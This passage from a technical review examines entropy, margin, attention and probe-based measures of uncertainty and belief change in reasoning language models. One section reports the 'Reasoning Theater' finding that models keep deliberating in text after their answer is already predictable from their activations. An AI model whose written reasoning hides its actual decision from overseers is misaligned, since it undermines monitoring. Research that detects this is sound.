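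However, a reflection that affirms earlier work doesn't prove that the answer was settled. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. Restarted from one point, it began with "Wait", "So", "Therefore" or "Thus", almost exactly as in the example of 107. But it affirmed 4,320, which is wrong. The two blocks can be ordered in 2 ways and the books within them in 3! × 5! = 720 ways, so the correct answer is 1,440. The model had just considered this two-block approach, so it may have been as uncertain about the answer as about the next word.

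The team also tested whether these uncertain checks are necessary. They set the probability of "wait" to zero wherever it fell below a threshold, so the model had to write something else. With a threshold of 0.3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average accuracy on four mathematics datasets was 65.2%, compared with 64.9% normally, and its responses were 6.5% shorter. For QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, a threshold of 0.7 left accuracy almost unchanged (92.1% instead of 92.2%) and shortened responses by 9.1%.

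This fits the idea that when the model is unsure whether to write "wait", the choice usually has little bearing on the answer. But a threshold of 0.9, which also blocks many fairly confident uses of "wait", lowered the 1.5B model's score by only 0.7 points and shortened its responses by 18.7%. Checks that begin with an uncertain "wait" may therefore be no more dispensable than most others. The model could also begin a check with a different word, so blocking "wait" may not have prevented the check.

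### Entropy in correct and incorrect solutions

Kim and colleagues plotted token entropy over the course of solutions to AIME 2024 problems by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base. Entropy fell in much the same way in correct and incorrect solutions. A model can evidently carry out a wrong approach with low entropy at each token.

Kim and colleagues' plot is good evidence that falling token entropy doesn't mean the model is heading toward the right answer. It is weaker evidence that token entropy misses doubt, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer also has low answer entropy. Testing that would require looking at wrong solutions in which the model was still unsure of its answer, and the plot doesn't separate these from confident mistakes.

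In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a difference in entropy between correct and incorrect traces, where Kim and colleagues found none. They also used AIME 2024, but they studied reasoning models that write long traces. In one pair of traces for the same problem, average entropy fell markedly after initial exploration in the correct trace but stayed high in the incorrect one. To check this across the dataset, they drew 16 random samples from all the traces, computed smoothed entropy curves for the correct and incorrect traces in each sample, and averaged the curves. Entropy again fell more sharply in the correct traces.

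Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) report a similar contrast on AIME 2025 in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*. They averaged entropy over each step of a trace. In correct traces it fluctuated at first, then settled and fell towards zero. In incorrect traces it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional sharp spikes.

Low average entropy still doesn't reliably identify the correct trace. Gwak and colleagues sampled five traces for each question and kept the one with the lowest entropy. On AIME 2025, this rule raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy to 48%, from 40% for an average trace, but lowered Qwen3-8B's to 60%, from 67% for an average trace. The test has 30 problems, so each gap is only two or three problems.

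*EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences. It measures how much entropy fluctuates, counting a spike wherever entropy changes by more than 0.7 nats from one token to the next.

| Model | Spikes in correct solutions | Spikes in incorrect solutions | Ratio | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.3 | 82.0 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.9 | 133.8 | 3.6 | 0.97 |

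EDIS also defines a score of the same name, computed from two more elaborate spike counts and the variance of entropy over the response. On 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the score separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for average entropy. Of the tenth of responses with the lowest EDIS, 91.1% were correct, versus 61.0% of the tenth with the lowest average entropy.

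### Models, smoothing and length

Differences between models may explain part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues used two models that had no training on long reasoning traces, and they report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives words such as "Wait" such low probabilities that it almost never writes them. If a sharp fall in entropy marks the point where a model stops exploring and commits to an approach, the fall should be clearer in models that explore at length.

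But the type of model can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B. From 128 responses to each problem, they kept the 8 with the lowest EDIS, which raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 40.9% to 61.9%. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this gain, because the selection was among responses to the same problem. Entropy in this model's solutions is therefore somewhat informative about correctness, even though the curves on AIME look alike.

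Results also depend on which problems are tested. Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and took a vote that gave more weight to responses with lower EDIS scores. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 49.0% under a simple majority vote to 72.3%. On AIME 2024 it rose only from 17.8% to 22.2%, and on AMC 2023 it fell from 57.5% to 55.8%. Kim and colleagues may have found no difference partly because they looked at problems where the signal is weak.

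Smoothing is a less likely cause. It spreads each jump over neighbouring positions, so it can hide what happens at a single "Wait", but it can't make one group of traces end at a lower level than another. Jiang, Wang and colleagues stretched or compressed each trace to 501 points and smoothed the curves with a width of 40. If this width is in points, a single jump affects roughly a third of the curve. Kim and colleagues do not describe their smoothing, so it may have hidden some small differences in their plot.

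Length alone could easily produce a gap. In the evaluations in *ERR+*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote an average of 12,958 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, with a limit of 16,384, so many of its traces were probably cut off. A trace that is cut off usually counts as incorrect and lacks a concluding passage, where the model restates its result in predictable words. Suppose entropy is 0.6 nats for most of every trace and falls to 0.1 in the conclusion. If every correct trace has a conclusion and half of the incorrect ones do not, the average curves will end at 0.1 nats for correct traces and 0.35 for incorrect ones, even if entropy had no relation to correctness before that. *ERR+* does not name the model behind its curves, so it is unclear how much truncation affects them.

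Differences in problem difficulty may also distort the curves, since correct traces come mostly from easier problems. Drawing 16 random samples from the same traces doesn't remove this imbalance, because each sample will tend to repeat it. The pair of traces from a single problem avoids the imbalance, but one pair may not be typical.

Length may also account for much of the difference in spikes, because Zhu and colleagues did not divide their counts by the number of tokens. If correct and incorrect solutions had the same rate of spikes per token, incorrect solutions would have to be 1.66 times as long as correct ones to produce the gap in the table for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 3.6 times as long for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Even the larger ratio is possible when easy and hard problems are pooled. Zhu and colleagues compared EDIS with majority voting, average entropy and another confidence measure,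 but not with a rule that prefers shorter responses.

The conflict therefore most likely comes from length and the mix of problems, and to some extent from the type of model. A direct test would use one reasoning model, compare only complete traces of the same problem, and measure answer entropy at the same positions as token entropy.

### Averages over several tokens

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to single-token entropy. The simplest is Chen and colleagues' moving average, which also reduces false alarms, where high entropy from a single open choice of word is taken for doubt about the answer. If the model writes "Wait" after "107" at an entropy of 1.09 nats and the next three tokens have entropies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.04, the average over the four tokens is only 0.32.

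Entropy averaged over neighbouring tokens can be low while the final answer is still open, as at "40 ÷ 5 =", where the neighbouring tokens are as predictable as the next one. The average can also stay high through a passage that the model could word in many ways. Gwak and colleagues' average over a whole step has the same limitations, and a long formula in the step can hide a brief rise in entropy.

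### The gap between the two likeliest tokens

Entropy sums over the whole vocabulary, so a large number of very unlikely tokens can make it high even when one token is the clear favourite. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.6 and 400 others have 0.001 each, entropy is about 3.07 nats. An even choice between two tokens has no favourite, yet its entropy is only 0.69 nats.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore use the top-two margin:

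M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. The margin is 0.599 for the distribution with the long tail and 0 for the even choice, so the even choice is closer by this measure. To show how far the measures can differ, the team generated 4,000 artificial distributions over 2,000 tokens. Among those with a margin between 0.3 and 0.4, the middle 90% of entropies ranged from 1.5 to 4.8 nats.

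Real distributions may differ less, since entropy is close to zero at more than half of the positions in Wang and colleagues' data. The team also used the margin to decide which tokens receive more of the reward in training. This beat the standard method, but they did not compare it with a version based on entropy, and they don't claim that the margin is better at finding where reasoning forks.

The margin also fails to separate doubt about the answer from doubt about the wording. It is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 after "107" and at least 0.98 after "40 ÷ 5 =", so, like entropy, it is a misleading measure of doubt about the answer at both positions. If the two most likely tokens are synonyms with equal probabilities, the margin is zero whether or not the answer is in doubt.

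### Attention entropy

Attention entropy is based on a different distribution, the weights that a model's attention blocks give to the positions in the text so far. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, average these weights within one layer and compute how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ / ln N

Here aⱼ is the weight on position j and N is the number of positions the token can attend to. Dividing by ln N keeps the result between 0 and 1 and stops it from growing just because the text gets longer. A token that attends equally to 2 of 100 positions has an attention entropy of 0.15, while one that attends equally to 50 of them has an attention entropy of 0.85.

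Attention entropy and next-token entropy are only weakly related. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 across 97,995 tokens, so a linear relationship would account for less than 4% of the variation. They point out that an uncertain step may rest on a few premises, while a predictable transition may draw on evidence from all over the text. For example, the word "therefore" could be nearly certain even when it depends on a long stretch of earlier reasoning.

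Attention entropy can therefore show how much of the context a token draws on, but it does not measure doubt. Wide attention could mean that the model is comparing two candidate answers or summarising a calculation it has already settled. Li and colleagues use the measure to study training and did not test whether it rises when the answer is uncertain.

### The shape of the curve

The last group of measures tracks changes in entropy rather than its level. This is sensible because the level depends heavily on how much predictable text a trace contains. Gwak and colleagues, for example, rescale the average entropy of each step to run from 0 to 1 within a trace. They then count the steps where the change in entropy is more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change.

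On AIME 2025, choosing the trace with the fewest such jumps gave 53% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 69% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 48% and 60% for choosing the trace with the lowest entropy. But the 69% for Qwen3-8B is only two points better than an average trace. Traces with more steps are also likely to have more jumps, so part of the gain may come from favouring shorter traces.

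EDIS has a similar weakness. Its formula counts a "peak-valley" spike at every token whose entropy is well above the lowest value earlier in the response. These spikes are meant to mark false confidence followed by renewed uncertainty, but nearly every response soon includes a token with almost zero entropy, and from then on the formula simply counts high-entropy tokens.

The formula for a "burst", which is meant to mark a steady rise in entropy, compares only two tokens a fixed distance apart. With a distance of four tokens, the isolated 2 in the entropy sequence 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 counts as a burst. EDIS is therefore close to a count of uncertain tokens, multiplied by a factor that depends on the variance. It may well help identify correct responses, but it does not show that a model lost confidence in an answer.

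*ERR+* adds up the falls in entropy from one token to the next, ignoring very small ones, and divides the total by the logarithm of the trace's length. But rises and falls must nearly cancel, because the changes in a trace add up to its last entropy minus its first, which is at most a few nats. In the paper's measurements on GSM8K after the first phase of training, falls totaled about 280 nats per trace, and rises totaled almost the same. A trace can therefore score highly because its entropy keeps jumping up and down, even if it never settles at a lower level.

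The curves in *ERR+* show that smoothed entropy declines more in correct traces, but they don't show that these traces have more frequent and larger falls from token to token, as the paper states. Such falls would require larger total rises as well, which is hard to reconcile with the extra spikes that Zhu and colleagues found in incorrect solutions. The smoothed decline is compatible with fewer jumps between individual tokens, and it matches the smoother descent that Gwak and colleagues observed.

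## Does the model's belief in its answer move when it backtracks?

Models backtrack more often on questions where their answer is unsettled, but the evidence is mixed on whether the answer shifts at the step where they backtrack. Testing this requires measuring, at each point in a trace, how likely the model is to give each possible final answer. Researchers often call this distribution the model's belief.

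### Three ways to follow an answer

Besides resampling and forced answering, researchers can estimate the model's belief by training a probe to predict its eventual answer from its activations so far.

These methods can give different probabilities for an answer at the same position, so they can also disagree about how much the model's belief shifts when it backtracks. In the problem about trees along a path, suppose the model has just written "So the answer is 8 trees." If it has to answer immediately, it gives 8 with probability 0.99 and 9 with probability 0.01. If it can keep reasoning, it corrects the error and ends with 9 in 70% of continuations. Resampling therefore puts the probability of 9 at 70%, and a well-calibrated probe for the final answer should too. When the model then writes "Wait, 8 is the number of gaps", the forced answer flips to 9, but the resampled share of 9 rises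 only from 70% to nearly 100%.

Costs differ even more. The table assumes a trace of 5,000 tokens and 250 sentences, and continuations that average 2,500 tokens.

| Method | What it estimates | Extra cost for one trace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The answers the model would reach if it kept reasoning | About 19 million tokens for 30 continuations per sentence | Sampling noise |
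| Forced answering | The answer the model would give now | 250 short answers | The sudden cut can itself affect the answer |
| Probe | The final answer that the activations predict | Almost none after training | The probe may pick up something other than a settled answer |

### Resampling from every token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took a single response from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and resampled from every token. At each position they considered up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and had the model write 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers, which the team combined into one distribution per position, weighted by probability. This took about a million tokens per response, so they studied only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

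To find sudden changes, they measured how far each distribution was from the one at the start of the response. They then fitted straight lines to this distance, allowing breaks between them, and counted a response as having a change if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no breaks. They found changes in 27% of responses on GSM8K and 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but in none on a simple coin-flip task.

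Some of the changes came at ordinary statements. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model began to write "Mia Sara" instead. From then on, nearly all the probability was on Mia Sara, although the model wrote nothing that resembled a reflection.

Conversely, a predictable backtracking word can't move the resampled belief much. Let p be the word's probability and o the share of continuations that end in a particular answer just before it. This share is an average over what could come next:

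o = p · o(word) + (1 − p) · o(other words)

Writing a backtracking word that has probability p therefore changes any answer's share of the resampled answers by at most 1 − p. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.95, writing it can change an answer's share by at most 5 percentage points. Stephen Cheng and colleagues found that, after most answer proposals, the probability that a backtracking word will follow is close to 0 or 1. When it is close to 1, any large shift in the resampled belief must come before the backtracking word or during the recheck.

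Small samples can also produce shifts that aren't real. An estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of 11 percentage points when the true share is 60%. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured this noise on 100 MMLU questions. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every sentence, with 200 continuations for each likely next token, and collected 1,000 continuations for two questions. With this much data, the jagged curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps. The noise fell roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, as expected if it comes from sampling and not from the model's sensitivity to every word.

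The team used this regularity to reduce the computation needed. Their method divides a trace into segments, adding a boundary only where it improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty. Within each segment, it pools the answer counts from neighbouring positions, giving closer ones more weight. A rise from 60% to 75% between two positions with 20 continuations each is only about one standard error. If ten such positions average 60% and the next ten average 75%, the difference is more than three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

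For the DeepSeek model, pooling with 30 continuations was as accurate as using about 90 without pooling. But on the 21 questions with jumps of at least 0.20 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities), the pooled estimates were slightly less accurate than the raw ones. That is a drawback for studying backtracking, where large jumps are of most interest. Neither resampling study sorted its change points by whether the model was reflecting at the time.

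### Brief flips and lasting changes

Forced answers also fluctuate. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and recorded the answer the model gave when forced to answer there. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's forced answer changed an average of 9.3 times per trace. Many changes reversed within a few sentences, and the average fell to 1.7 when the team counted only new answers that lasted for several sentences.

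The team recorded the most probable answer each time, so random sampling of the answer can't explain these flips. The forced answer may be sensitive to what the last sentence mentioned. A single flip next to a "Wait" is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, but the rate varied widely by task. Excluding brief flips, the answer changed on about 1% of questions that required choosing a software tool, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 76% of mathematics problems. Long reasoning evidently does change the answer when a problem requires calculation.

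Whether the model's answer changes when it rechecks may depend on when in the trace the recheck comes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the sentence after which confidence in the forced answer rose most. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In many traces, the model gave other forced answers before this "commitment boundary", with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped them. After the boundary, the model still often hedged and rechecked, but the forced answer stayed largely the same.

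The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. A study that averages over all rechecks therefore combines rechecks from before and after the boundary, in proportions that vary by model.

The choice of traces probably makes the boundary look sharper than it usually is, because Scalena and colleagues kept only those in which the model's answer without reasoning was wrong and reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. They also tested the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. But the second test left the working that had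 led to the answer intact. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers, so the later text still has some effect.

### Answer probes in *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, most directly compared a model's belief in its answer with its backtracking. They studied the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Each question has four options, so a probe only has to predict one of four letters.

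An ordinary linear probe uses the activation at a single token. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the best one predicted the model's final answer with 32% accuracy, averaged over all positions, compared with 28% for a probe trained on random labels. The team concluded that the model does not keep its current answer available at every token. In the middle of a phrase such as "let me recall the definition", for example, the activation may contain little information about which option the model favours.

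An attention probe can draw on the whole trace so far. It learns how much weight to give each token's activation and predicts the answer from the weighted average. It reached 88%. Its training used traces cut at random points, so that it would work early in a trace as well as late.

On MMLU-Redux, both the probe and forced answering could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while Gemini 2.5 Flash could not infer it from the text until later. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning "performative" because the text still compares options after the answer has become predictable. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. However, the team had trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux, and it was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, averaging 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS.

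The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash find what they call inflection points, of three types:

- backtracks, which explicitly correct earlier reasoning ("No, that's wrong")
- realizations, which bring a new insight ("I just realized")
- reconsiderations, which question earlier reasoning ("Let me reconsider")

The judge was instructed to mark only genuine changes of course, so inflection points exclude some reflection, including many checks that merely confirm an answer. This should make a link with changes in belief easier to find than searching for a list of keywords would.

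### More backtracking on uncertain questions

To compare traces, Boppana and colleagues called a trace "high confidence" if the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. They then counted inflection points on MMLU-Redux.

| Model | High-confidence traces | Inflections per 100 steps in these traces | Inflections per 100 steps in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
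| GPT-OSS 120B | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Inflection points were about twice as frequent in the less confident traces. Backtracks alone were rarer, but they were also more frequent in the less confident traces, at 0.3 per 100 steps versus 0.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.6 versus 0.7 for GPT-OSS.

According to the abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The table supports a weaker claim. Most inflections occurred outside the high-confidence traces, but so did most of the steps. DeepSeek-R1 had 3.8 inflections per 100 steps overall, which implies that its high-confidence traces contained roughly 28% of the steps and 15% of the inflections. For GPT-OSS, the figures are about 16% and 10%.

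The comparison also did not measure changes in the model's belief. A trace in which the probe stays at 85% throughout would count as less confident, even though the belief never changes. Counting inflections per step corrects for uncertain traces being longer, but not for question difficulty.

### No consistent link at the moment of backtracking

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether inflections and changes in belief occur close together. They defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer between consecutive steps. They then compared the ten steps after a shift with ten-step windows that contained no shift, and ran the same comparison in the other direction.

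For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. Shifts were not noticeably more common after an inflection on either dataset.

The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. The main text describes inflections as coming before shifts on both datasets, but the appendix reports that on MMLU-Redux a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of windows without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond, the appendix reports that inflections were less likely after a shift. Changing the shift size or window length altered the results substantially, and the team concluded that there was no consistent relationship.

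These findings are compatible with the difference between traces. Suppose a model answers two questions in 50 steps each. On the first, its belief never moves and it backtracks once, at step 25. On the second, its belief shifts at steps 10 and 30, and it backtracks at steps 5, 20 and 45. It backtracks more on the question where its belief is unstable, yet no backtrack coincides with a shift. Hard questions could encourage both backtracking and belief shifts, which would link the two across questions even if they didn't occur together more often than expected by chance within a trace.

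The window test doesn't fully separate these possibilities, because it pools windows from different traces. In a high-confidence trace the leading answer stays between 90% and 100%, so a 20-point shift is impossible and the trace contributes only windows without shifts. If inflections fell at random within each DeepSeek-R1 trace, and a fifth of the windows in the less confident traces contained a shift, inflections would still be about 1.2 times as common after shifts as elsewhere. Pooling could therefore explain part of a doubling, but not all of it.

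Ten steps is also a wide window for GPT-OSS. It averages 6.4 reconsiderations per 100 steps, so about half of all ten-step windows would contain at least one by chance. A better test would compare windows within a trace and use shorter ones where traces have enough steps.

Individual traces show that backtracking and a change in belief can coincide. In a question about the output of a Python 3 command, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 first gave about 90% confidence to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. But in a question about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence.

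### Mutual-information peaks at "Wait"

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* tracks how much the activations at each token reveal about the correct answer. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so the study uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) instead. HSIC is high when examples with similar activations also tend to have similar answers.

The study compares the last-layer activation at each token with the model's activation when it reads the reference solution. A value counts as a peak if it is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile for that trace. Peaks made up 0.5% of steps for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 4.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The activations at peaks often predicted "Wait", "Hmm" or "So" as the next token, but also words such as "Let" and "The".

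These peaks are not direct evidence of a change in belief. They are measured against the correct solution, whatever answer the model favours, so a model could become more certain of a wrong answer without producing a peak. The reference solution also includes the worked steps, so a high value may reflect the type of problem or the style of the solution.

The paper proves that an error rate can be lower when the true mutual information between the activations and the answer, summed over the whole trace, is higher. The proof does not show that the answer improves at "Wait" when HSIC peaks there.

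The study also found that blocking the words that occur at peaks reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. But words such as "So" and "Let" begin many steps in a trace, while most tokens in a large vocabulary would rarely have appeared anyway. The experiment shows that these words matter to performance, but showing that they accompany a change in belief would require comparing the model's answer distribution before and after them.

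### Reversals without words

A model can also reverse its answer without writing any reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. The developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so it can give an answer after any of them. Cui and Ye recorded the probabilities of four answer options after each of 30 passes, using 260 questions with 25 orderings of the options.

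A case counted as a backtrack if one answer led for at least three consecutive passes, and a different answer later led for at least three and remained the model's choice at the end. This happened in 32% of cases when the wrong options were plausible. In one example, when classifying a starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm".

In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown includes only the three wrong options, so a fairer baseline is a third, which is still well below 72%. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals and another wrong option in the rest.

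Cui and Ye also report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal, and attribute the difference to the revision. If the 34% is relative, accuracy was about 39% in cases without a reversal. But the two groups contain different cases, so the difference does not show how accurate the model would have been had it not reversed its answer. Stopping the model before it changed its answer would give a direct comparison.

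This is good evidence that a change of answer doesn't require a word such as "Wait". It is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning models, because the reversals occur within the computation of a single token. The answer that leads early may also reflect unfinished processing rather than a settled answer.

### When an answer probe predicts the next mention

Probes can also give a misleading picture of belief. When a model names the options it is comparing, its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether a probe for the final answer could be detecting the upcoming name instead. They trained one probe to predict the upcoming name and another of the same kind to predict the final answer, then applied both at the token before the model named a wrong option.

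On synthetic logic puzzles, the activations of Qwen3.5-4B predicted the next option with 97% accuracy (chance was 23%), but predicted the final answer with only 22% accuracy, close to the chance rate of 19%. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. In Qwen3.5-4B's conclusion, accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model stated it and reached 86% one token before. High accuracy may therefore show only that the model is about to write the answer.

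This problem is especially relevant to backtracking, because models often mention other answers when they recheck their work. If a model writes "Wait, could it be B?", a probe that picks up which answer is about to be mentioned may move towards B just before the letter appears. The shift would coincide with the backtrack even if the model were no more likely to choose B in the end. So a close match between the probe and the text would also not be enough to tell whether the model's belief had moved.

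Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They applied an attention probe to Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on 467 MMLU questions, at positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. At one of the two layers they tested, the probe's accuracy was 63 points above baseline when predicting the final answer and 23 points above baseline when predicting the next option mentioned. The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had named any option. This supports the early predictions in *Reasoning Theater*. However, the model, task, probe and positions all differ from those in the puzzle experiment, so it is unclear what reversed the result.

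Being able to predict the answer early does not prove that the model has decided on it. The answer may be predictable because of how the model usually handles that kind of question, and later reasoning could still change it. Altering the activations can test this further. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer token and found that correctness changed in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and 55% for a 32B DeepSeek-R1 model on ProsQA. The direction evidently affects the output, but removing it could prevent the model from writing an answer it had already reached.

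In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-4B's activation just before it named one option with an activation from just before it named another. The model then named the other option next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The option a model is about to mention can therefore change with almost no effect on its final answer. Resampling before and after a backtrack would avoid confusing the two, because it counts final answers.

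## Can a model's confidence be read from its activations?

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its activations, and the estimates are often better calibrated than the confidence the model states. But the estimates measure different things depending on how they are built. A probe trained on right and wrong answers estimates the chance that an answer is correct, while one trained on the model's own ratings estimates the confidence the model would state if asked. The two can be very different when the model is sure of a wrong answer. The attention probes in *Reasoning Theater* predict which answer the model will give, whether or not it is right.

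| Readout | Built from | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | Answers marked right or wrong | The chance that an answer is correct |
| Probe for stated confidence | The model's own ratings | The confidence the model would state |
| U-Space | Lists of words for doubt and certainty | How far an activation leans towards words for doubt |

### Predicting whether an answer is right

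Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and QwQ-32B to predict whether the intermediate answers in a reasoning trace were correct. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a keyword such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted each chunk's answer and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into a neighbour that had one. Each probe took as input the last-layer activation at a chunk's final token.

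In the trace about trees along a path, the first chunk would end just before "Wait, 8 is the number of gaps" and be labeled "wrong". The probe therefore reads the activations just before the model backtracks. The probes were small networks with at most one hidden layer. For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the team's selection procedure chose a probe with no hidden layer, so a single direction in the activations was enough.

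On new questions from the dataset used in training, most AUROCs were above 0.7. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B they were 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The 32B distilled Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, although that test included only 104 answers to 25 problems.

The team also measured expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted answers into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a probe assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half the answers and 0.4 to the other half, and 80% of the first group and 35% of the second are right. Its ECE is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. The probes' ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

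Neither a low ECE nor high accuracy guarantees that a probe is useful. The QwQ-32B probe for GSM8K had an ECE of 0.03, but it classified almost every answer as right, including nearly all the wrong ones. The Llama-8B probe for AIME was accurate 85% of the time, but its precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the answers were right, so classifying every answer as wrong would have been accurate about 88% of the time.

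When the team tested the Llama-8B probes on other datasets, the probes' ranking of answers transferred better than their probabilities. A probe trained on MATH did as well on GSM8K as one trained on GSM8K. On AIME, the MATH probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME, but its ECE was 0.28 instead of 0.10. A probe trained on GSM8K was close to chance on KnowLogic, with an AUROC of 0.56.

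Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict correctness before the model had reached its answer. On MATH, the Llama-8B probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at its best. About 70% of the test answers appear to have been right, so always predicting "right" would have done as well as the probe at the halfway point. These figures are therefore weak evidence that activations encode correctness early. AUROC is a fairer measure than accuracy here, because the probe was trained with extra weight on the rarer class, and this can lower accuracy even when the probe ranks answers well. AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk.

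A probe trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a comparable model not trained on long traces, performed much worse. The team suggests that training on long traces strengthens the information about correctness. But part of the gap may come from the amount of data. Llama produced one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

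### Stopping when the probe is confident

A probe can also be used to decide when a model should stop. Zhang and colleagues cut each of Llama-8B's traces on MATH at the first answer that the probe rated above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a probe threshold of 0.8, which used about the same number of tokens.

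Much of the text after a confident reading was therefore unnecessary for the final answer. Each new chunk starts at a word such as "wait", so that text includes many rechecks of answers the probe had already rated as probably right. The team concludes that the model has information about correctness that it doesn't use efficiently. A simpler possibility is that the model does use this information but keeps checking out of habit, or because it requires more certainty than the threshold does.

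### A broader benchmark

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested the method under harder conditions. They collected 347,496 traces from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the estimators to predict whether the final answer was correct, using questions from ten datasets, then tested them on six others that covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning.

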